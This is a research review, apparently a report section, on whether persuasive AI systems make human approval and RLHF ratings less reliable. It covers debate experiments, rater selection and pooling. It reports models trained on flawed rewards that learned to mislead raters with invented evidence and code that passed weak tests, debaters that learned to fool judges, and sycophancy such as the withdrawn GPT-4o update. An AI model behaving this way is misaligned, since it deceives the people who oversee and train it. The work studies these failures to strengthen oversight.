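Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the consultant, and it lied much less convincingly than the human consultants. Judges accepted the wrong answer from a dishonest human 40% of the time, but from a dishonest GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Honest GPT-4 also convinced them less often, 74% of the time, compared with about 88% for honest humans (a figure inferred from the overall accuracy). Judges were therefore 5.7 times as likely to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right as when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio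 that was only 2.2 for humans. Approval was far more informative with GPT-4, the less persuasive consultant, because its lies were so easy to spot.

Greater skill seemed to have the opposite effect in debate, where judges were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 debaters and 84% with human debaters. Neither this rise nor the fall in consultancy from 80% to 74% is statistically reliable. GPT-4 and the humans also differed in ways other than persuasiveness, as GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations and its training had probably discouraged it from lying.

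Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a better test in 2024, using language models of different strengths as the experts. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, according to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in debate, where making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

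This result is the clearest available answer to whether persuasive skill makes approval less informative. Greater skill makes approval less informative when a judge hears one adviser who is often wrong, but it can make approval more informative when she hears two who disagree. A more skilful lone adviser is better at hiding the weak points of a bad answer. When both advisers improve, the one with the bad answer also faces a better critic, and the one with the good answer has more real evidence to use.

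### A test with a recent model

The models in those studies are now old, and the experts had a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues tried debate with Claude Opus 4.5, which had no secret text but knew more than the judges. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that few judges would know well. One was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges chose an answer, either read a debate or questioned a single adviser for three rounds, then chose again.

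| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser (80 judges) | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 51% → 49% | 57% → 73% |
| Two opposed advisers (92 judges) | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 41% → 58% | 58% → 68% |

A single adviser corrected mistakes about as often as a debate did. But among judges who started with the right answer, the adviser talked 44% out of it, compared with 11% in debate. So the opponent helped here mainly by protecting people who were already right. As in the quiz, one-sided persuasion moved people both toward and away from the right answer and made them more confident.

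Judges who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. Their final accuracy was only 9 points higher than that of judges with one adviser, and the groups were small enough that this gap could be due to chance. The debate group also happened to start with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct. Carro and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and did not have specialists check them. Still, the difference in how often judges gave up right answers is large enough to take seriously.

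Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across this experiment and another in which judges discussed the debate with each other afterward, 61% of all post-debate verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who were at least 75% confident. The discussions made judges more confident but not more accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have firm views on. Human judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, and debate did better than consultancy for every kind of judge. Carro and colleagues note that debate helped people less in that study than in their own, though their own judges started from a lower level.

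### When an opponent doesn't help

Debate looks good in these comparisons partly because consultancy is a harsh test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges in the studies by Michael, Khan, Zachary Kenton and their colleagues did worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF. A real system usually argues for what its training has led it to treat as correct, and it may be right far more than half the time.

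*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap by starting with an answer from a stronger model and adding a critic whose job was closer to checking the answer than to opposing it regardless. Carro and colleagues report that this helped only when the debating models were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage.

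Other results fit that condition. Carro and colleagues report that in Kenton's 2024 study, where language models judged stronger ones, debate didn't consistently help judges more than answering alone, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In earlier experiments with the same kind of reading questions that Michael and colleagues used, short debates didn't help judges.

The condition also matters for developers who use AI graders instead of people. When Carro and colleagues had language models judge the debates without first assigning them beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, narrowly missing statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

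Debate can't supply a fact that neither debater has, so it does little about mistakes that every available model shares. It works best on errors that one model makes and another can expose, such as a suppressed error message in an agent's log.

Training systems to win debates could also teach them new ways to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026 that used AI judges. In one, debate training made models less likely to chase high scores at the expense of good work. In the other, it improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge.

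## Rating studies: do persuasion gains carry over to training?

An AI system that is good at changing people's opinions won't necessarily be good at winning their approval. Raters reward confidence, agreement and length as well as correctness, so training on their choices could make a system's mistakes more convincing. But the best-known experiment to report this effect had serious faults, and nobody has tested whether the systems that change the most opinions also get the most wrong answers approved.

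### How rating differs from a persuasion experiment

| Feature | Attitude experiment | Rating task | Persuading the rater is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal | Argue for an assigned view | Answer a request | Harder |
| Length of exchange | Usually 7 to 15 minutes of conversation | Usually one finished answer | Harder |
| Prior views | Often an opinion already | Often none | Easier |
| Time per item | Enough to finish the conversation | From a few seconds to about ten minutes | Easier, because checking takes longer than reading |
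| Number of outputs | One persuader | Two answers, or one for a thumbs-up | Harder when two answers disagree |
| Tools for checking | Usually none | Sometimes a source text, a search engine or software tests | Harder |
| Pay and quality control | Same pay whatever people conclude | Anything from bonuses for accuracy to no pay at all | Harder with bonuses |
| Repetition | One conversation | Many answers, from a system that the developer keeps retraining | Uncertain |

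In a rating task, nobody tells the AI to defend a false claim, which helps the rater. But an AI that has learned something wrong may still defend it in the same confident style it uses for correct answers.

The shorter exchange also helps the rater, since a single message from GPT-4.5 persuaded people less than a conversation did in the 2025 British experiments. The shorter time limit probably hurts her, because she has time to read a wrong answer but not to find the sentence in the source passage that disproves it. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

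Paying raters for accuracy and giving them tools can make up for some of this. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict on the reading questions and $1.50 for each wrong one. Their programming raters had ten minutes and could run each program on their own test cases. Users who click a thumbs-up aren't paid to be accurate and often have no tools for checking the answer.

Judging hundreds of answers may help a rater learn a system's habits, as the quiz takers seem to have done with Claude, or it may tire her and lead her to look for shortcuts. Meanwhile, the developer retrains the system on her choices and gives her new answers to judge. Participants in attitude experiments don't face a persuader that has adapted to their earlier reactions.

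No study has measured these differences on a common scale, so we can't add them up. But they clearly protect some raters more than others. A programmer who compares two versions of a program and can run both has most of the protections in the table. A user who rates a single answer about her own blood pressure has almost none beyond the fact that nobody told the AI to persuade her.

### What carry-over requires

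Gains in persuasion can affect training only if the system can persuade people in the setting where they rate it, tends to do so without being told to, and is rewarded for it in training.

The attitude experiments establish persuasive ability only for the tasks they tested, and a model that is persuasive at one task may not be at another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares fifteen models on nine automated persuasion tests. In one test the model argued for a social or political opinion, in another it played a con artist asking for money, and in a third it rewrote a text to make it more persuasive. The tests should have ranked the models in roughly the same order if they all measured one ability, but seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation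 between two tests was 0.25 for all the models and zero for the five most advanced, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in models' willingness to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on a test of this because it corrected the claim in 64% of the paragraphs where it should have defended it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Still, leaving out direct refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

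The switch from attitudes to ratings may not in itself be a great obstacle to carry-over. Some of the tests scored a change of belief, some scored the argument itself, and some scored what the listener did. Tests that scored the same kind of outcome agreed no better with each other than with the rest, and what the model had to argue for seemed to matter more. But eight tests are too few to be confident about this, and in most of them the listener was another language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

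*This House Debates AI* (2026), by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, used human raters to judge 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written which side, and they chose the model as the winner in 51.2% of verdicts, or about 256 of 500. It ranked sixth among the 21 debaters on average score. Raters usually scored it higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and convincingness.

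If raters could only judge polish, they should have picked the model in well over half of their verdicts. The nearly even result suggests they could judge more than polish to some extent, at least when they had read both sides. Their own opinions tended to move towards the side they had named the winner, whether human or AI. Approval and persuasion went together, though we can't tell which caused the other. The debates had no correct side, so raters who picked the model weren't making a mistake.

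Researchers know less about whether models tend to persuade without instructions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured attempts at persuasion, successful or not. They gave models 600 statements, from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and told them to persuade a simulated user of each one. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many models often tried, even on harmful subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued for joining ISIS.

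These models were instructed to persuade, but a rater's question contains no such instruction. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion that emerges covertly, or as part of a longer strategy, is a different case. But a model may not need to start with an inclination to persuade. If its answers vary in how convincing they are and raters prefer the convincing ones, training will give it that inclination. The reward therefore matters most, and Wen and colleagues set out to test its effect.

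### An experiment on the whole chain

Wen and colleagues first trained a small Llama 2 model to choose between two possible answers to reading questions and argue for its choice. They then applied reinforcement learning, using either a reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar answers or one fitted to votes from Arena, the public leaderboard.

They also trained a small programming model. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, and this automatic reward matched raters' verdicts about as well as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). However, the training run did not use raters' approval directly.

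Finally, 35 people with experience in reading tasks and 10 students with experience in Python judged the models' answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the later answers, although the models were hardly more accurate.

| Task and source of reward | False approval rate before and after | Rise in points | Relative rise | Wrong verdicts before and after |
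|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that false approvals rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage points, so the relative increases are much larger.

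The raters' verdicts on the reading task became nearly worthless. In the first row of the table, they were wrong more than half the time. If the model picked the right answer about half the time, as it would by chance, the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 1.3 to about 0.7, so an approved answer was more likely to be wrong than a rejected one. With the reward from Arena votes, the ratio fell from about 1.4 to barely above 1. These ratios are rough because Wen and colleagues calculated false approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong.

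Raters put in at least as much effort after the change as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the newer outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The decline was also widespread, with 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, making more mistakes after the change.

Raters' comments help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier one often produced irrelevant quotations or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence looked relevant and the arguments stayed consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the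 full set, compared with 58% of the full set for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### The faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report finding what they describe as major bugs in the code. During training on the reading questions, the software kept only the start of each passage, about a tenth of the average passage length, and the reward model received no passage at all. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that nearly nine in ten of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle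 the question.

The reading model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so arguing better was the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version that used Arena votes. They gave the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and told the model to reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased during training, whereas in the original set-up accuracy had slipped as reward increased.

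Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. Real raters can't read a long article to check every answer, so they hid the passage from the reward model to put it in the same position. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do so. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper doesn't mention these choices. They also noted that the human judges had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations, even though it was supposed to be in their position.

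The reply is fair about the reward model, because a grader that can't check the passage is in much the same position as the rater with the ibuprofen question. Raters' weaknesses are a reason to study a flawed reward, but they don't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, which makes it impossible for the model to succeed honestly. The reading results may still apply to questions that a model can't answer and a rater can't check, but they don't show what RLHF usually does.

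The correction doesn't show that RLHF is harmless, either, because Chandna and colleagues reran the training but not the human study. A model with 72% accuracy still gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and nobody knows whether people would have found those answers more convincing than the earlier mistakes. The missing text also can't fully explain the original result. When the researchers cut the passages again and kept the newer model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

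Nobody has rerun the programming experiment. Its software cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the study's two results, although it comes from a small model, ten raters and a reward that didn't come from people.

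### Agreement

Researchers have better evidence about what raters reward than about how training on those preferences changes models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset released by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. A statistical model then used the labels to predict which answer the human chose, and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

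Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, under the earlier assumptions about training, a 56% preference for agreement could lead a system to agree about 92% of the time.

Results from real training are more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy (seeking approval in unwanted ways) increased and others decreased, probably because the reward model also rewarded many other things. They also found that people usually preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a mistake, but not always. Wen and colleagues point out that the misleading answers in that test came from a model instructed to deceive.

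A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case that raters simply like agreement. The researchers distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement with a user. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three sets of preferences, after checking that its judgements matched people's about 92% of the time.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
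|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowd workers imagining that they wrote the request | Users with their own requests | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 | −2.3 |

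(A margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.)

In most pairs from Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement arose where the user was right, where it amounts to a preference for good answers. The worrying exception is Arena, whose voters strongly preferred answers that went along with invalid claims about morals or relationships, perhaps because the claims were often their own. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred answers that didn't go along with such claims.

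So the tendency to reward flattery depends on who is judging and what the developer asks them to do. Automatic grading doesn't remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI graders whose rubrics stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Its rate of undeserved agreement was about 3 points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

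Agreement also isn't persuasion, so a rater who resists every argument could still reward it.

### Assertiveness, length and style

Assertiveness is closer to persuasion, since it can make someone believe a claim they would otherwise have doubted. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. One group of raters scored the answers for quality and another marked their errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

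Raters missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. This second mistake is especially bad for a developer because the raters got the comparison backwards. Cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

Carelessness doesn't explain these mistakes. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes gave raters an answer to a different question, and the raters marked it down more than 97% of the time. But they also rated such answers as less factual, which suggests that their overall impression affected their judgement of each quality.

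Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters rewarded the tone. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Their evidence on training is preliminary, as they say, because models differ in many ways besides the use of RLHF. The finding about missed errors is stronger because the researchers changed the tone deliberately. However, it comes from 2023 models, and the researchers testing the hypothesis also checked the errors.

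Operators of public leaderboards have treated length and formatting as a problem for years. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, published rankings that adjusted for them. The ordinary ranking gives each model a score and predicts votes from the difference between two models' scores. LMSYS added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to this calculation, giving each its own score. A model's adjusted score should then reflect something other than style.

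LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* found that length mattered most. Its coefficient was 0.238, about eight times that of headings, the most influential kind of formatting. A positive tone helped a little, and emoji made almost no difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load.

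Some of the preference for length is surely deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete. The adjustment can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so it removes credit for both. It also doesn't count factual claims, which seem to account for much of the persuasion in conversation. It changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on whatever made people prefer the longer answers.

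### The GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best example of approval misleading the training of a commercial system. OpenAI already had a main reward signal that kept flattery under control, but it believes the update's changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened that signal's influence. Each change had looked beneficial when considered separately.

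Users' taste for flattery may therefore do little harm while other rewards outweigh it, then suddenly show up in a model's behavior when a developer changes the balance of rewards. This would fit the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2's reward model, which also combined many preferences.

OpenAI's automatic tests missed the change because none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company has since promised to include such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user comparisons look good. That amounts to admitting that approval can't be the final test. The case is strong evidence that approval failed as a check on the finished model. It is only moderate evidence that approval caused the flattery, because OpenAI describes no experiment that removed the clicks and kept everything else the same.

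### What remains untested

Training on approval can probably increase flattery, based on OpenAI's experience. It plausibly also makes factual mistakes more convincing, because raters miss errors in assertive text and a reward model will learn whatever raters prefer. Wen and colleagues' programming result supports this, but no sound experiment has shown the effect with human ratings as the reward.

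No one has tested whether the results of attitude experiments carry over to ratings. The reward model trained on belief change in the 2025 study shows that a developer can select for persuasion on purpose. It doesn't show that ordinary approvals would do the same, or that being able to change opinions about a tax would help a model defend a wrong answer about a drug.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would start with one recent model and a few thousand questions that have known answers but that raters can't answer from memory, such as questions about drug interactions or the terms of a long contract. They would give the model all the information it needed to answer them. They would then train one version on raters' choices, another on correct answers, and a third on how much its replies change people's beliefs. They would repeat each kind of training several times, because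 a single run can go wrong by chance.

New raters would judge right and wrong answers from every version without knowing which version wrote them. No version would be told to persuade. Some raters would see one answer and others two, all with the time limits and tools that developers give their own raters. The same versions would also be tested in an ordinary attitude experiment.

If persuasion carries over, the versions that change more opinions should have higher false approval rates and lower likelihood ratios, even after adjusting for question difficulty. If training on raters' choices raises approval for both right and wrong answers without lowering d′, having raters compare two answers would remove most of the harm. If the version trained on raters' choices changes no more opinions than the version trained on correct answers but still gets more mistakes approved, developers should worry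 less about political persuasion and more about the tricks that work on raters.

The human ratings would be affordable. Telling a false approval rate of 30% from one of 35% takes roughly 1,400 independent verdicts on wrong answers for each version. With the same number on right answers, each version would need about 2,800 verdicts. These would cost about $8,400 at $3 each, the most that Wen and colleagues paid for reading questions. The training would cost more, but AI developers already have the models, raters and software.

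## Who is more easily persuaded, and whether raters can be selected for resistance

If some people are much harder to fool than others, a developer could get better data by choosing its raters well. People seem to differ a good deal in how easily they are fooled, though not much by demographic group. But the people who are hardest to persuade aren't always the best judges, because some resist good answers as firmly as bad ones.

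### Differences between groups

In their 2026 experiments on British policies, Hackenburg and colleagues used 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics to divide listeners into 49 overlapping groups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the size of AI's lead clearly varied with only two characteristics, the listener's starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. AI led by 8.7 percentage points among people who were relatively opposed to a proposal at first and by 3.7 points among those who were relatively favourable. It led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

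These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure who is easiest to persuade. Suppose AI moves one group by 12 points and humans move it by 5, while AI moves a second group by 20 points and humans move it by 15. The second group is much easier to persuade, but AI's lead there is only 5 points, compared with 7 in the first. The scale may also explain part of the result for starting attitudes, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, whether an AI or a human is arguing.

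The political scientist Alexander Coppock has argued that people from different groups change their minds by similar amounts when they receive the same information. His experiments on advertising in the 2016 campaign fit this view, because independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans. If he is right, a developer would gain little resistance by recruiting raters from one group rather than another, and would have to test people individually to find resistant ones.

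### Differences between individuals

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the most compliant people followed Claude on all ten questions and the least compliant on only one. Chance alone would produce most of that range. If all 354 of Claude's partners had been equally persuadable, each with a 67.5% chance (the observed average) of following it on any question, about seven would still have followed it on all ten and about one on two or fewer.

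The spread of the scores is more informative than the extremes. If everyone had been equally persuadable, the standard deviation would have been 14.8 points, but it was 20.2. After removing the variation due to chance, the real differences between people have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

The same calculation is more useful when done separately for right and wrong answers. The standard deviation across people was about 6 points in how often they accepted Claude's right answers and about 24 points for its wrong ones. Someone one standard deviation more resistant than average would accept about 22% of wrong answers instead of 46%. Even if she also accepted slightly fewer right answers (84%), her likelihood ratio would be close to 4, compared with 1.9 for the average quiz taker.

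These estimates are rough. Most people accepted nearly all the right answers, which left little room for differences. Someone who caught Claude in a lie early may have distrusted it for the rest of the quiz, so some of the variation may reflect luck with the questions rather than lasting traits. Still, people seem to differ most in how often they accept wrong answers, the error a developer most wants to avoid.

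### Knowledge, thinking habits and trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) looked more closely at what protects people. They asked participants 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The questions were so counterintuitive that students did no better than guessing.

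When the AI disagreed with someone, the chance that the person gave in depended on how sure they had been. Among people who rated their confidence at 50 out of 100, the chance estimated from a statistical model was 82% if their first answer was right and 83% if it was wrong, so giving in revealed almost nothing about whether the AI was correct. At a confidence of 90, the figures were 60% and 77%. Confidence mainly protected right answers, presumably because people who were sure and right often knew why, whereas stubbornness would have protected wrong answers as well. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, on 677 conversations from all four experiments, so it needs confirming.

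Expertise seems to help in other settings too. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about stocks, people who considered themselves more expert were less swayed by the AI's recommendation, even though they reported more moral trust in the AI. This result was exploratory. The AI also hadn't invented any evidence, so being swayed less was not necessarily wiser. The paper also describes a study by Yeo and colleagues of deceptive AI arguments, in which people could doubt parts of an argument but still be swayed by the whole, especially if they knew little about the topic or scored low on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuition.

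Personality questionnaires predict less about who gives in. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave participants a standard scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 points more likely to give in to the adviser. Most of the link came from one part of the scale, need for cognition, which measures how inclined people are to think hard. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that part gave in 3.9 points less often. If that relationship is linear, hiring only the top tenth would reduce the rate of giving in by about 7 points, which is small compared with the differences in the quiz. The analysis also adjusted for whether the adviser was right, so it measures resistance in general and doesn't distinguish people who mainly reject bad advice from people who reject good advice just as often.

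*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured persuasion as a shift in people's confidence in experts after a conversation with an AI. People who had more trust in the AI's competence tended to be persuaded more, while those who had more emotional trust in it tended to be persuaded less. People who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but the study found no link between this knowledge and how much they were persuaded. *Annie, Are You Okay?* points out that a person can be sceptical of AI in general but lack the knowledge to resist a particular recommendation.

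Long experience with a system may not help either, unless raters find out when it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, each student first had four conversations with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. The AI then argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of.

| | Gave up a right answer to an AI that had always been right | Gave up a right answer to an AI that had always been wrong |
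|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students who didn't | 38% | 48% |

(The difference in the second row could be chance.)

Students who got no feedback treated the two AI systems alike. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study grew warier of Claude even without feedback, but their questions were easier, so they could catch more of its lies themselves. A rater who has judged thousands of answers without learning which were right may therefore be no better at judging them than when she started.

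The 67% figure raises a different concern, that raters may approve a larger share of the remaining mistakes as AI systems become more reliable. Students had good reason to trust an AI that had been right four times, but that trust made them much more likely to accept its one bad answer.

### Choosing raters by discrimination

Suppose a developer is considering four raters, and half of the outputs they judge are good.

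| Rater | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | Likelihood ratio | Approved outputs that are good | Rejected outputs that are bad | How often she picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 80% | 77% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 67% | 78% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 80% | 88% |

B approves fewer outputs than A, but her likelihood ratio is twice as high, so her approval is much better evidence of quality. C is equally stubborn whether an output is good or bad, so her approval is no evidence of quality. But she rejects as many bad outputs as B and D do, so all three would get the same score on a test made up only of persuasive wrong answers.

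B's advantage over A is also smaller than the likelihood ratios suggest. Her discrimination (d′) is 1.09 and A's is 1.03, so the main difference is that B has a stricter threshold. They would do about equally well at comparing pairs of answers, and A's rejections would be the better guide to which outputs to discard. A developer can make A stricter by telling her to approve only what she is sure of, but it can't as easily give her D's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, so it should select raters for that ability.

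To measure how well raters tell good outputs from bad ones, the developer can mix outputs of known quality in with the ones it wants judged. These should include right and wrong answers that are equally well argued. Plainly written answers of both kinds are also useful, because they help identify raters who have simply learned to distrust anything long and confident. Mistakes that have already fooled earlier raters make especially good test items.

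Ordinary attention checks don't select for resistance to persuasion. They remove careless people, but careful people can still be wrong about something they don't understand. Jones and colleagues excluded everyone who missed any of three easy questions disguised as normal ones. In their first experiment, 24 of the remaining students heard a false claim from an AI with a perfect record, and 96% of them accepted it. The claims concerned questions on which the students had been unsure, as raters are in many tasks.

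The test also has to be long enough to limit the effect of luck. If raters vary as much as the quiz takers did, a rater who scored 40 points above average on five persuasive wrong answers would really be only about 24 points better than average. With 20 such answers, she would really be about 34 points better. Some of the highest scorers will always have been lucky, so the developer should retest them on new items before relying on their scores.

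A rater who knows she is being tested, or who notices that half the answers are wrong, will probably be more suspicious than in her daily work, where most answers may be fine. Planting a few test items in that daily work gives a more realistic measure. The developer would also have to keep replacing the items, because a system trained on the chosen raters' approvals will learn whatever persuades those raters in particular.

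A developer should test raters' expertise in the same way. A pharmacist will probably reject the wrong answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril however well it reads, because she already knows about the interaction. But she may be persuaded by a wrong answer about contract law, and people's ratings of their own expertise can differ from what they know, so the developer would need a separate test for each subject. Experts also cost more than crowd workers, so the developer might send them only the questions on which ordinary raters approve many planted mistakes.

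None of this is possible with thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users, because a developer can't choose who uses its product. At most, it could give some users' clicks more weight than others'.

### Pooling raters

A developer could ask several people about each output instead of finding better raters. Whether this helps depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose 11 raters like A judge each output independently and the majority decides. The group approves nearly all good outputs, but it also approves 75% of bad ones, compared with 60% for a single rater. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Each rater is more likely than not to approve a bad output, and a majority vote magnifies this tendency.

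A stricter rule, requiring nine approvals out of 11, solves the problem. The group then approves 91% of good outputs and only 12% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. A panel of mediocre raters can therefore be excellent if the developer has measured their error rates and set the threshold to match.

But this works only if raters' mistakes are independent, so that one rater being fooled by an output doesn't make it more likely that another is. Suppose instead that 60% of bad outputs fool everybody and the rest fool nobody. The group then approves 60% of bad outputs however many votes the developer requires, and the developer learns no more about those outputs from 11 raters than from one.

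Real raters probably fall somewhere in between, but they likely share many errors. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly missed false claims, and personalizing arguments makes them only slightly more persuasive. If Coppock is right that different groups respond alike, a false argument that persuades one rater will tend to persuade others.

People can share an error before anyone tries to persuade them. When Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students, the share who chose the right answer ranged from 88% on the easiest question to 19% on the hardest. On the hardest, a majority vote of 11 such students would be wrong about 99% of the time, so an AI that argued for the popular wrong answer would need to do little persuading.

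A panel whose members know different things should do better than a larger panel of similar people. A pharmacist can recognize a mistake that ten lay raters on her panel all miss, but a majority vote would overrule her. The developer could instead weight each rater's vote by their record on planted items in that subject, or treat a rejection by a rater with a strong record as a reason to have the answer checked.

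### What selection leaves out

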